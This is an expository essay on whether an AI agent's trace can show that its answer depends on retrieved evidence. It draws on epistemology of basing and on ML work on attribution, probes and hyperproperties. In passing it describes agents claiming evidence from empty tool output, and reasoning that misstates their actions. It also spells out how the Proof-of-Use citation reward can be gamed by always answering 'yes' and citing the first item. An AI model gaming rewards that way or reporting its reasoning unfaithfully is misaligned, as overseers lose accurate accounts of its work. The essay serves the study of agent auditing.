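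Ma and colleagues tested more directly whether an agent uses what it finds. They kept the structure of a tool's response but replaced the text with the single word "content". In the example they publish, DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information it was looking for and would now check something else. That statement can't have depended on retrieved information, because the response contained none. They say they saw the same pattern consistently, but they print only one reasoning step, give no rate, and don't report whether the agent's final answers changed.

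### Rewards for using evidence

Proof-of-Use, the training method that Ma and colleagues propose, requires the agent to write "yes" or "no" after each tool response to declare whether the response was helpful. Every item in the response, such as a web page or a paragraph, has an identifier. If the agent writes "yes", it must cite the items that helped before it continues its reasoning.

The citation reward for a step is +1 if the declaration has the right format, a "yes" comes with at least one citation, a "no" comes with none, and every cited identifier exists. Otherwise it is −1. The program averages this reward over the steps, and an agent that answers without calling a tool receives 0.

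The sensitivity reward tests whether the declaration changes with the content of the evidence. In the main experiments, the program picks one step per run, alters the tool response, and compares the model's probability of writing "yes" before (q) and after (q′) the change.

- If the agent wrote "yes", the program replaces the text of the cited items with passages on unrelated topics. The reward is q − q′.
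- If the agent wrote "no", the program replaces the text of one item with a passage that looks relevant to the question but need not be true. The reward is q′ − q.

If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.2 when the evidence is removed, the agent earns 0.7. An agent whose probability stays at 0.9 whatever evidence it receives earns nothing.

The answer reward combines two scores:

R_a = α R_support + (1 − α) R_correct

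A language model judges how well the cited items support the final answer (R_support) and whether the answer agrees with a reference answer (R_correct). The weight on R_support, α, shrinks as the agent's answers become more accurate, so training emphasises support at first and correctness later. The total reward is the average of the citation, sensitivity and answer rewards, or −1 if the output breaks the basic format.

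Ma and colleagues applied Proof-of-Use to a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, after training it on example runs generated by GPT-5. They compared it with DeepResearcher, retrained with the same tools, on seven sets of questions. Proof-of-Use scored higher on all seven, by 4.2 to 10.6 percentage points, with a language model grading the answers. The largest gap was on 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require several facts, where Proof-of-Use scored 78.0 percent and DeepResearcher 67.4 percent. On biomedical questions from the BioASQ set, adding an irrelevant tool lowered Proof-of-Use's score from 45.6 to 43.9 and the original DeepResearcher's from 38.9 to 31.8. When a tool returned only the word "content", the Proof-of-Use agent called the response unhelpful and wrote that it would try another tool.

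We would expect these gains if the agent had learned to use its evidence, but they do not show that this was the cause. The GPT-5 examples may also have helped, although they were not enough alone, since a version trained only on them scored 41.9 percent on 2WikiMultihopQA.

The rewards also allow tool-call hacking. The citation reward is itself a structural check. It tests the form of the declaration and whether the identifiers exist, but not whether the cited items are relevant to the question. An agent that wrote "yes" and cited the first item every time would earn the full +1 at each step. Bhardwaj and colleagues call a check self-attestation when the party under test supplies the value that the check examines. Requiring a citation with each "yes" fits this description, because the agent writes both.

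The sensitivity reward is harder to earn without looking at the evidence, but it depends on the "helpful" verdict, not the final answer. Suppose the program replaces the advisory with a text about gardening. The predetermined agent could become less likely to write "yes" for the "helpful" verdict, earn the reward, and still answer "yes, fixed in 4.3". To do this, it only needs to recognise whether a passage is on topic.

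A subtler change to the advisory would not solve this problem, because an advisory that lists 4.2 as safe is just as helpful as one that reports a flaw. The reading agent should write "yes" in both cases, even though its answers about 4.2 should differ.

The support score does concern the final answer. It would penalise the predetermined agent for answering "4.3" when the advisory names 4.4, but the ordinary correctness reward would too. When memory and the advisory agree, both agents receive the same score. In practice, a model that has learned to tell relevant passages from irrelevant ones may also be more likely to use the relevant ones, which could explain some of the improvement.

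### Evidence that the written reasoning does not mention

Agents have many more results to keep track of in longer investigations. Ríos-García and colleagues ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific domains, including identifying metal ions in solution, planning chemical syntheses and running molecular simulations. They report that agents ignored evidence in 68 percent of the annotated traces and revised a belief after a refutation in 26 percent. They conclude that the way such agents reach their results cannot justify those results.

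The percentages come from a much smaller set of traces (626, according to the paper's appendix), all from runs in which the agent wrote out its reasoning between calls. Claude Sonnet 4.5 annotated them in two passes. It first labeled the items in each message as hypotheses, tests, judgments and so on, counting every tool output as evidence. It then linked the items, for example where a piece of evidence informed a judgment or contradicted a hypothesis, and gave a supporting quotation for each link. A program then searched the resulting graphs for patterns such as "evidence non-uptake", an item of evidence with no link to any later reasoning.

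The 68 percent is the share of traces that contain this pattern, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. An agent that makes more tool calls also has more chances to leave evidence unused. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which performed best and tended to make the most calls, had the highest rate of non-uptake. It also revised its beliefs after refutation most often.

| Model | Traces with evidence non-uptake | Traces with revision after refutation |
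|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81 percent | 41 percent |
| GPT-4o | 77 percent | 21 percent |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 35 percent | 13 percent |

The appendix text gives different figures for the first two models (88 percent non-uptake for both), so these rates are uncertain. The 26 percent for revision is a share of all annotated traces, including any in which the agent's hypothesis was correct from the start and nothing refuted it.

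The labels describe what the agent wrote, so they can be wrong about whether it used the evidence. Because the annotation scheme has no direct link from evidence to a final answer, the annotator could classify the advisory as ignored if the reading agent read it and answered without comment. If the predetermined agent wrote "The advisory confirms that 4.3 fixes the flaw", the annotator would probably add a link, even though the answer didn't depend on the advisory.

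In two of the published excerpts, what the agent wrote doesn't match what it did. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 obtained a list of 20 molecules with the formula C₁₈H₁₄O₂, including the correct answer. It wrote that it would go back to the list and focus on molecules with methyl ester groups, but then simulated methyl 9-phenanthrenecarboxylate, which can't have been on the list because its formula is C₁₆H₁₂O₂. In the other, GPT-4o mistook a directory for a file, and Ríos-García and colleagues write that it never revised this belief. But a later script in the same run uses a file inside that directory, so the agent had apparently corrected its mistake without saying so.

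Three experts reviewed the annotations of 25 traces and agreed with the annotator on 95.7 percent of items. However, they seem to have judged the labels and links Claude produced, whereas a finding of non-uptake depends on links that are absent. Claude had instructions to omit any link it was unsure about. It also worked through each trace in windows of 20 messages, so it could easily miss evidence that the agent used much later. The study is therefore good evidence that these models, from 2024 and 2025, often failed to discuss their results, but weaker evidence about how often the results failed to influence them.

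### Correct results with the wrong explanation

An agent can use its data to reach a result and then ignore those data when explaining it. Eulig (2026) calls this "Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism" in *Position*. Eulig gave coding agents a simulation of a light detector embedded in ice and asked whether photon arrival times could distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons. A run counted as a case if the agent's data supported its result, but its explanation contradicted those data or was broader than they justified. This happened in 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 runs with two Gemini 2.5 models.

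Three of the cases involved the same mistake. The agents measured what fraction of an event's photons arrived in roughly the first quarter of the event's duration. At a distance of 10 metres, the average was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, and the agents concluded that electrons produce a sharper burst of early light. But electron events contain about eight times as many photons, and a few late ones stretch the total duration, so most of the others fall in the first quarter. Eulig looked at the same events and counted the photons that arrived within one nanosecond of the first. That fraction was 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons, which means the muons had the sharper burst.

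In another case, the instructions included a false claim about which particle produces more early light. The agent checked the claim against its data and correctly rejected it. It then chose a different measure, the spread of the arrival times, and defended that choice by asserting that muon arrival times have an intrinsic spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own table gave 6.73 nanoseconds at 10 metres. So an auditor who finds that one conclusion in a trace rests on evidence can't assume that the others do.

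These agents may have reasoned badly from their data rather than started with a predetermined conclusion. Turri's Miss Improper does the same when she interprets good evidence with tea leaves. Eulig believes that the explanations reflect the agents' actual inferences but did not verify this. The runs establish that the failure occurs but not how common it is, because they all concern one physics problem and Eulig was the only annotator.

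### Confirming an answer that one already expects

A search can be useful even when it leaves the answer unchanged. Programmers rerun tests after fixing a bug, even though they expect them to pass. Similarly, an agent that remembers that version 4.3 fixed a flaw should still open the advisory, because the maintainers may have amended it. If the advisory still lists 4.3, the agent has learned that its information is up to date.

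A check is worth making only if it could come out differently when the answer is wrong. Reading the current advisory meets this condition, but searching only for pages that contain "fixed in 4.3" does not, because every page it finds will seem to support the answer. The agent must also be ready to change its answer if the result is not what it expected. An agent that meets both conditions has evidential dependence, even if its first answer came from memory.

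Eulig proposes a check that a faulty explanation can fail. It derives a prediction from the agent's explanation for a setting that the agent did not use to support it, then compares the prediction with data from the simulation. This exposed four of the seven faulty explanations, and Eulig caught the other three by recalculating with a measure already known to be sound. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the runs, so catching all seven does not show how well they would work on new runs. A wrong explanation can also pass if its predictions are correct in every setting tested. Eulig grants that checking results alone can be enough when an agent will work only in conditions like those of the test.

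The *Roseanne* example shows that an agent's early answer need not be final. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* compares runs with and without the critic, including on the question of whether Nick Carter or Brady Seals has released more solo albums. The agent immediately answered Carter, which was wrong. With the critic's interventions, it did more research and answered Seals. A trace that contains the first answer, the research and the changed answer gives some reason to think the evidence mattered. If the research had supported the first answer, the trace would contain the same steps whether or not the agent had been ready to change its mind.

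## Could a trace show that the evidence caused the conclusion?

On the causal account of basing, an answer rests on the advisory only if the advisory caused or sustained it in the right way. No structural check tests for this. Turri supports the account with the example of Butch, a butcher who can judge the weight of a slab of meat by eye to within a pound. Butch sees a slab on a scale that reads 25 pounds, and the slab also looks to him like 25 pounds. He has two good reasons to believe that it weighs 25 pounds, but he believes it for only one of them. Turri thinks something must explain which reason that is, and that the best explanation is that this reason caused the belief and the other did not. Similarly, an agent that remembers an advisory and then reads it has two possible sources for its answer.

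### Producing a belief and sustaining it

Paul Moser proposed a detailed causal account in 1989. As *Recent Work On The Basing Relation* (Korcz, 1997) presents it, a person's belief P is based on a justifying reason Q if believing Q and associating P with Q sustain the belief in a non-deviant way. To associate them, the person must at some time have been aware that Q supports P, and must still be disposed to turn to Q when looking for evidence. Korcz objects that this is too demanding, because someone who learns from an astronomy textbook that the sun has spots also relies on the textbook's reliability, but may not notice this until later.

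The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a reason that sustains a belief to a rope that holds up a hanging plant. A reason can also produce a belief without sustaining it. For example, most people believe that tigers are native to Asia but can't remember how they learned it. Some philosophers think the belief still rests on the forgotten source, because that source produced it. Others think a belief needs a reason the person still has, such as having usually been right when they felt sure about similar things.

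The predetermined agent may be in a similar position. If its model was trained on the advisory, that earlier copy produced the answer the agent now repeats. One could then say that the answer rests on evidence, but that evidence is the earlier copy, not the tool output. The useful question for an auditor is what sustains the answer when the agent gives it. A language model computes new text from its current input, so a tool output can sustain the answer, as the rope does, only if it affects that computation.

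An auditor can use a trace to rule out causes. If the harness cut off the advisory before the paragraph that names 4.3, the agent did not get its answer by reading that paragraph. But even if the advisory reached the model before it answered, that doesn't establish that the advisory caused the answer. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may overlook or misinterpret a record in its context.

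### Causes that work by the wrong route

Even if an auditor could prove that the advisory caused the answer, the answer might not be based on it. In an example by Alvin Plantinga, a man suddenly sees Sylvia, gets rattled and spills hot tea on his leg, which makes him believe that his leg hurts. His belief that he sees Sylvia helped cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it is not his reason for believing it. Philosophers call this kind of causal connection a deviant causal chain.

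The same thing could happen to an agent. A long search can easily exceed the limit on how much text a model can take in at once, as *Traverse* (2026) notes. Suppose a harness makes room by dropping the oldest messages. The agent calls read_advisory, which returns the advisory followed by hundreds of pages of discussion, and the user's question drops out of the context. With no question to answer, the model follows a standing instruction to report a flaw and recommend the latest release when in doubt. The latest release happens to be 4.3, and the agent answers "yes, fixed in 4.3".

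The tool output caused this answer, because a shorter output would have left the question in the model's input. But unrelated text of the same length would have had the same effect. The run passes the structural checks, since the agent made the right calls in the right order and "4.3" appears in the advisory. A list of calls and results would not be enough for an auditor to discover the problem, but a trace containing the model's exact input at each step would be, because the question would be missing from the last input.

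### McCain's three conditions

McCain (2011), in *The interventionist account of causation and the basing relation*, tries to exclude deviant causes by building on James Woodward's theory of causation. In this theory, X causes Y if an intervention on X would change Y in at least some circumstances. An intervention sets the value of X from outside and affects Y only through X. According to McCain, a belief is based on a set of reasons R, in the way that doxastic justification requires, if three conditions hold at the time in question:

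1. Directness: for each reason in R, some intervention on it would change the belief while all other relevant factors are held fixed at some value.
2. Actual causation: for each reason in R, some change from its actual value would change the belief. In this test, other direct causes may take any values that would have left the belief as it was.
3. Sufficiency: if the reasons in R stayed as they are and all other direct causes were absent, the person would still have the belief.

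McCain illustrates the difference between direct and actual causes with a fire. Someone plants an incendiary device, which fails, but a short circuit produces a spark and the room burns. The short circuit is an actual cause but not a direct one, because it works only through the spark. The device counts as a direct cause because it could have started a fire without the spark, though it is not an actual cause of this fire.

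To apply the conditions to the running example, let R contain only the advisory the tool returned, and assume the model's memory is the only other possible source of the answer. The question and the harness stay fixed.

The reading agent meets all three conditions. If we hold its memory fixed and change the advisory to list 4.2 as safe, its answer changes to "no", so the advisory is a direct cause. This change starts from the actual run and leaves the memory as it was, so the advisory is also an actual cause. If we erase any memory of the flaw and keep the advisory, the agent still answers "yes, fixed in 4.3", so the advisory is sufficient.

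If a predetermined agent never uses what an advisory says, directness fails because no change to the advisory affects the answer, whatever the memory contains. Actual causation fails for the same reason. Sufficiency fails because, without its memory, the agent would have no source for "4.3" even if it had the advisory.

The conditions give a stranger result for an agent that would use the advisory only if it remembered nothing. In the actual run, the agent remembers 4.3 and ignores the advisory. But the test for directness lets us set the memory to blank, and then the advisory affects the answer. The test for actual causation also allows this, because blanking the memory while keeping the original advisory would not change the answer. Sufficiency holds too, so the three conditions imply that the agent based its answer on an advisory it ignored. McCain believes that Woodward's theory can handle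 cases in which one cause pre-empts another, but leaves the details to Woodward.

McCain's account deals better with deviant chains, because it counts neither seeing Sylvia nor the long tool output as a direct cause. If we hold the scald fixed, whether the man saw Sylvia makes no difference to his belief about his leg. Similarly, if we hold fixed that the question has dropped out of the context, whether the tool output was an advisory or unrelated text makes no difference.

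All three conditions concern the result of an intervention, and the trace of a single run does not contain that result. McCain can stipulate it in a thought experiment, but an auditor would have to intervene to find out.

### Evidence that passes through a summary

Requiring direct causes is a problem for agents that take notes. *Traverse* describes a search agent that can choose to reset its context, but must first summarise the information worth keeping, and then continues from that summary. If our agent wrote "4.2 has a flaw, fixed in 4.3", cleared its context and answered, the advisory would not be a direct cause of the answer, because changing the advisory while holding the summary fixed would not change the answer. McCain's account then implies that the answer is not based on the advisory.

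McCain considers the same problem for chains of inference. Sally believes p, and believes that if p then q, so she infers q. She also believes that if q then t, so she infers t. Her belief in p is not a direct cause of her belief in t, so her belief in t is not based on p. McCain replies that her justification for t still depends on p. Her belief in t is based on q and is justified only if her belief in q is justified, and her belief in q is based on p.

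For agents, this reply suggests auditing each link separately. A predetermined agent could open the advisory, write the summary from memory, and then base its answer on the summary. An auditor who tested only the last link would find that the answer rests on the summary, and might miss that the agent wrote the summary without using the advisory. The trace at least shows where the links are, since it contains the summary and the point at which the context was cleared.

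Software that measures a prompt's influence can make the opposite mistake. According to *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), the usual methods add up the prompt's direct influence on the output and discard any influence that passes through text the model wrote in between. They could therefore underestimate the advisory's influence if the agent wrote down what it had learned before reaching its conclusion. The paper proposes a graph that also traces influence along these indirect paths.

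### Causes that manifest a disposition

Turri doubts that directness is enough. In his example, a random fault in Wilt's brain makes his belief that the lettuce has wilted directly cause a belief that the Patriots will win twelve games. No other mental state comes in between, but the lettuce is clearly not his reason for believing this about the Patriots. An agent might have a similar quirk, so that the identifier of one advisory makes it answer "yes, fixed in 4.3". The advisory could satisfy all three of McCain's conditions if we treat it as a single factor that is either present or absent. We would have to test the identifier separately from the rest of the text to find that the report of the flaw had no effect.

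On Turri's own account, you hold a belief for a reason if and only if the reason's causing the belief manifests at least some of your cognitive traits. These are dispositions or habits of forming and keeping beliefs, such as trusting what others say or reasoning from "p" and "if p then q" to "q". Turri explains "manifest" with a microwave oven. When the oven boils a cup of water by heating it with microwaves, it manifests its power to boil water. If a badly insulated wire in the oven catches fire and the flames boil the water, the oven causes the water to boil without manifesting this power. Turri does not define manifestation further, because he thinks we understand it well enough from such cases.

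It isn't enough for one link in the chain to manifest a trait. The man who spills his tea is disposed to believe that his leg hurts when it does, but he isn't disposed to infer pain from Sylvia's presence. Likewise, the agent with the overlong tool output follows its standing instruction as it normally would, but that doesn't mean its answer manifests a disposition to learn from advisories. *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, by Ru Ye, adds a different requirement, that the reason must cause the belief because the person takes the reason to support it.

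Turri suggests that his approach extends to machines, which have stable features that enable them to produce certain results in normal conditions. An agent could therefore have a disposition to answer from advisories. A single trace is poor evidence of this disposition because it covers only one set of circumstances. Many traces would be better evidence, especially if they included advisories that were published after the model's training and whose contents it could not have predicted. If the agent's answers regularly agreed with those advisories, that would be good evidence of the disposition.

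But an agent that tends to use its evidence may not do so on a given occasion. It might read advisories carefully for obscure packages and answer from memory for well-known ones. A good record over many runs makes it more likely that the agent used the advisory this time, just as Miss Knowit's record at earlier trials would count in her favour. Establishing that the agent did use the advisory would require evidence about this run.

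### Measuring which parts of the context mattered

Some researchers look for this evidence in the model's own probabilities. Context attribution gives each part of a model's input a score for its contribution to the output. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) defines the task as estimating how the model's behaviour would have changed if parts of the context had been removed. A common measure is the drop in the log-probability of the answer:

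drop(s) = log p(a | C) − log p(a | C without s)

where a is the answer, C the context and s the part removed. The model doesn't have to generate a new answer, because the program only computes how likely the old one would have been. Testing every part separately still takes many computations for a long context. The paper gives an algorithm that estimates all the scores to within an error ε with a number of evaluations proportional to √(log(1/ε))/ε, which does not grow with the number of parts. Methods based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes inside the model, are cheaper, but *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) warns that they can be unreliable substitutes for causal interventions.

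Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, adapt attribution to agents. They reveal the trace to the model one item at a time and compute the probability of the agent's final action after each item. The score of item i is

gᵢ = log p(a | items 1 to i) − log p(a | items 1 to i − 1)

so an item scores highly if the action becomes much more likely when it appears. Within the highest-scoring items, they score each sentence by how much the probability falls without it and how well the sentence alone supports the action. One of their illustrations is an agent that issues a refund when a customer has only asked about a delayed parcel. The method traces the refund to a memory of earlier refunds that earned good ratings.

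In the running example, the answer "yes, fixed in 4.3" should become much more likely when the reading agent receives the advisory, if it has had no earlier clue. For the predetermined agent, the answer should already be likely before the advisory arrives. But the score depends on the order of items. If a search result is already titled "Flaw in 4.2, fixed in 4.3", the title gets most of the credit and the advisory gets little, even if the agent would have changed its answer on reading a correction. If the agent writes "so the fix is in 4.3" before answering, that sentence may get credit that belongs to the advisory.

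Qian and colleagues based their case for the method on only eight traces, which they constructed and ran with one model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark of more than 1,300 traces. Each is labelled with the item judged to be the main cause of the agent's behaviour, and some are also labelled with a chain of contributing items. A language model helped to produce the labels and people reviewed them, so the labels are judgments about what drove the agent. A method that agrees with them may only match the annotators' impression of the trace.

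The benchmark also treats a tool call and its result as one item. This makes traces from different systems easier to compare, but the benchmark can't distinguish an agent that used an advisory from one that only opened it. The benchmark also simplifies by requiring one main cause. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) points out that one action can contain several decisions with different origins. An agent might issue a refund because of a company policy and take the order number from a database. In the paper's method, the auditor therefore specifies which aspect of the action to explain.

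### When the model already knows the answer

Attribution has particular trouble when the evidence and the model's memory agree, which is the case that matters most here. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a page of software documentation that correctly states that a function is available in version 1.x of the pandas library. The model may have learned this in training, in which case removing the page hardly changes the answer, and the page gets a low score even though it supports the answer.

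Trinh and colleagues tested four attribution methods on three models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. They trained the models further on one collection of cybersecurity documents and withheld another. They then built contexts for 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with three passages from the first collection and three from the second. The agreement between the passage rankings before and after training was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. Training should not have changed the rankings much if attribution scores measured only what a passage contributes. The three methods that rely on the probability of the response tended to give lower scores after training.

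Trinh and colleagues also used the scores to guess whether each passage came from the training documents. The best result was 52 percent correct, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. This is discouraging for using the scores to distinguish what a model read in its context from what it remembered from training, but it doesn't prove that the scores fail to track what the models used. The labels record which passages were in the training documents, and a model can read a passage in its context even if it has trained on the same text. Trinh and colleagues also had to invent the rules for converting scores into guesses, because the original methods don't include any.

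A deeper problem is that these methods remove text. A reading agent that also remembers the fix may give the same answer without the advisory, even though it would have changed its answer if the advisory had named 4.4. A low score therefore fits both the predetermined agent and a reading agent that already expected what it read.

### Detecting an answer before the agent gives it

Researchers can also look for signs that the model had its answer before the evidence could affect it. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to predict the model's eventual answer from earlier activations.

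In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this with two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, which write out long reasoning before they answer. The researchers used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly requires recalling facts, and from the harder, graduate-level GPQA-Diamond. At each stage of the reasoning, they compared the probe's prediction with that of another language model that read only the reasoning so far. On MMLU-Redux, the probe predicted the answer with high accuracy almost from the start, while the other model could not do so until the reasoning revealed the answer.

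Boppana and colleagues measure this mismatch as the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rise during the reasoning. A value near zero means that they rise at about the same rate. The difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.435 and 0.227 for GPT-OSS. When the researchers stopped the reasoning as soon as the probe was confident, the models generated up to 80 percent less text on MMLU-Redux and 30 percent less on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Much of the reasoning on the easier MMLU-Redux questions was therefore unnecessary for reaching the answer.

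Early answers are less common when a model has to work something out. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), two small models worked on school mathematics problems. They could give the correct answer after the first step in fewer than 5 percent of the problems they eventually got right. *Why2Speak* (2026) used a probe to predict whether a model would act or abstain. Through the first three quarters of the reasoning, the probe scored 0.64 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This was about as good as a prediction from the text alone. At the end of the reasoning, the probe scored 0.976, but the paper cautions that a probe at that point may only pick up what the model has just written.

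### A readable signal is not yet a cause

A probe can succeed by reading information that has no effect on the model's behaviour, so Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) combined probes with interventions in *Therefore I am. I Think*. They studied whether two models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, would call a tool. Their probes scored above 0.9 on the same 0-to-1 scale before the models had written any reasoning.

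The researchers then subtracted the average activations in runs without a tool call from the average in runs with one, and added a multiple of the resulting vector to the activations in new runs. With the largest multiple and reasoning switched on, this reversed between 11 and 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model, the test and the direction. A similar vector from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. In one example, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool sets the volume. The model normally explains that it can't play music. After the intervention, it reasons its way to setting the volume to 100.

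Activations of this kind can therefore influence the decision, but it is less clear that they normally determine it. Adding the difference once would move an average run without a tool call to the average run with one, but the researchers multiplied it by 4 to 12, and by 10 to 30 in one setting. They also kept adding it while the model reasoned, so the experiment does not isolate a decision made before the reasoning. Even a decision made that early could take the evidence into account, because the model had already processed the user's request and the list of tools.

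Probes can also appear to detect a model's conclusion when they only detect what it is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and examined its activations just before it first named a wrong candidate. A probe trained to identify the candidate the model was about to name was right 96.6 percent of the time. A probe trained to identify the model's final answer was right only 22.1 percent of the time, not much better than the 18.6 percent expected from guessing.

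This does not discredit all early readings. When Han and colleagues tested another model, Qwen3-8B, on multiple-choice questions, the final answer was much easier to read than the next option the model would mention. Even before the model mentioned any option, the probe predicted the final answer with accuracy 40 percentage points higher than always guessing the most common letter. The two experiments used different models, tasks and probes, and an attempt to identify which difference mattered failed because some of the probes did not train properly.

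Han and colleagues also experimented on the puzzles by replacing the activations just before the model named one candidate with those from just before it named another. The model then named the other candidate in 70 percent of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5 percent, compared with 0.3 percent without the intervention. They describe this result as exploratory. It illustrates how activations can strongly control the next words with little visible effect on the conclusion. In a separate test, they pushed the activations in the direction that the probe associated with a different final answer, but the answer changed in none of 400 cases. The push was meant to confirm that the method could change answers at all, so when it failed, they drew no conclusion about the cause.

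In the experiments by Boppana, Esakkiraja and Han and their colleagues, no tool output arrived between the early reading of the activations and the decision it predicted. Applying the technique to the running example would mean reading the activations before the agent opened the advisory. If a probe already predicted "yes, fixed in 4.3", that would give some reason to suspect the predetermined agent. But the reading agent may also expect that answer, from memory or from the title in the search results, and still be ready to change it if the advisory disagreed. If the advisory agreed, the probe would have predicted the reading agent's answer correctly too.

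## Could one trace show that different evidence would have changed the conclusion?

The reading agent and the predetermined agent give the same answer in the actual run, but their answers would have differed if the advisory had listed version 4.2 as safe. Counterfactual accounts of basing use such differences to define what it means for an answer to rest on evidence. Under these accounts, one can prove that a single trace cannot establish that an answer rests on evidence.

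### Giving up an answer when the evidence is gone

In *The Basing Relation and the Impossibility of the Debasing Demon*, Bondy and Carter describe it as natural to think that if we didn't have our reasons, we wouldn't hold our beliefs. The simplest version turns this thought into a definition, on which a belief rests on a reason if and only if the person would not hold the belief without the reason. This definition gives the right result for the jurors. Without the evidence, Miss Knowit would no longer think Mansour guilty, but Miss Not would, because he would still look suspicious.

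The definition can also give the wrong result for reasons unrelated to basing. Suppose deleting the advisory makes the harness crash. Even the predetermined agent would then give no answer, so the definition implies that its answer rests on the advisory. A dispositional account avoids this error. As Bondy summarises it, a belief rests on a reason if the person is disposed to revise or give up the belief on losing the reason. A disposition is a tendency that need not show in every situation, just as a glass is fragile even when packaging keeps it from breaking. The crash stops the run without revealing any tendency in the agent to give up its answer.

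Philosophers disagree about whether a disposition of this kind must involve a cause. *Epistemic Reasons and the Basing Relation* (2001) argues that it need not for background beliefs, which a person holds without currently thinking about them, but that a causal account is better for conclusions reached by deliberation. An agent's final answer is more like the latter. In *Dispositions and the problem of the basing relation*, Vahid rejects earlier attempts to use dispositions to exclude deviant causes, but still uses a dispositional account to work out which causes count. For agents, then, the counterfactual is probably best understood as a test for the right kind of cause.

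Checking whether the agent would change its answer if the evidence were missing is still too weak a test. Many agents have an instruction to answer "I can't tell" when a search returns nothing. A predetermined agent with this instruction would stop answering "yes, fixed in 4.3" if the advisory disappeared, but would otherwise give that answer whatever the advisory said. Its answer depends only on whether an advisory exists, so it lacks evidential dependence.

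### Why a check on one trace cannot settle the matter

We can prove the limit using the simplest form of the running example. The advisory lists 4.2 as either affected or safe, and the agent answers yes or no. If the agent always gives the same answer to the same advisory, there are only four ways it can match answers to the two advisories.

| Agent | Answer if 4.2 is affected | Answer if 4.2 is safe | Does the answer depend on the advisory? |
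|---|---|---|---|
| Reading agent | yes | no | yes |
| Predetermined agent | yes | yes | no |
| Agent that always answers no | no | no | no |
| Agent that reverses every advisory | no | yes | yes, but wrongly |

Suppose the advisory lists 4.2 as affected, and the reading agent and the predetermined agent make the same calls and write the same reasoning. Their traces are then identical, so a check that is a function of the trace alone returns the same verdict for both. That verdict is wrong about the predetermined agent if it says the answer depended on the advisory, and wrong about the reading agent if it says the answer did not.

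This holds for any check that uses only t, whether it is a string comparison, a language model acting as judge or a human expert. A judge with some randomness might give different verdicts on the two runs, but the probability of each verdict would be the same for both.

The proof works for any trace, because we can always describe an agent that makes the same calls and gives the same answer whatever the tools return. A trace also can't prove that an answer did *not* depend on the evidence. If the advisory lists 4.2 as safe and the agent answers yes, it may be the predetermined agent or the one that reverses every advisory. The reversing agent resembles Turri's Mr Lacy, who starts from good evidence but applies a bad rule. In the table, each answer to a single advisory fits one agent that depends on the advisory and one that doesn't, so we need the answers to both advisories to identify the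 agent.

The proof would not apply to a record that included the model's activations, because these could differ between the two agents. However, activations are hard to interpret, for the reasons Han and colleagues' experiments illustrate. More detailed timestamps or a complete list of tokens would not help if these were also the same for both agents.

### Properties of sets of runs

Computer scientists ran into the same limit when they tried to define security. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, represent a system as the set T of all the traces it can produce. A *trace property* P is also a set of traces, and the system has the property if all its traces belong to P:

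T ⊆ P

One of their examples is the rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. An auditor can test each trace separately against this rule. The same is true of AgentLTL's rules about the order of calls.

Other requirements don't work this way. Noninterference is the policy that commands from users with a high security clearance must have no effect on what users with a low clearance observe. Whether a trace is acceptable under this policy depends on whether the system can also produce another trace, in which the secret commands are missing and everything the low-clearance users see is the same. Clarkson and Schneider call such a requirement a *hyperproperty*. It is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies the hyperproperty H if its whole set of traces is one of them:

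T ∈ H

A limit on average response time across all runs is another example, because one slow run is acceptable if enough others are fast.

Evidential dependence is roughly the opposite of noninterference. Suppose we treat the advisory as a secret and the answer as public. A security engineer would approve of the predetermined agent, because nobody could learn from its answer what the advisory said. The reading agent would leak the secret every time. For an agent without randomness, we can express the predetermined agent's property as

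for all t and t′ in T: if s(t) = s(t′), then a(t) = a(t′)

where s(t) is everything the agent has at the start of the run, including the question, and a(t) is its answer. Dependence on tool outputs is the negation: T contains two traces with the same start and different answers. If the agent and the harness are otherwise deterministic, only the tool outputs can explain the difference.

Two traces are therefore enough to refute the claim that the tool outputs make no difference. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement *2-safety* if any violation can be shown with at most two traces. Proving the claim is much harder. Even many pairs of runs with matching answers would not be enough, because an untried advisory might still change the answer.

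Clarkson and Schneider found that every information-flow policy they examined was a hyperproperty and not a trace property. They did not prove this in general, because such policies have no universally accepted definition, but they believed that information flow is tied to "correlations between (not within) executions".

The limit also affects the languages developers use to write rules. In *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014) point out that standard temporal logics can refer to only one execution path at a time. They propose HyperLTL, a logic whose formulas can refer to several paths at once. AgentLTL builds on a standard temporal logic, so its rules can't compare the agent's answer with its answer in another run.

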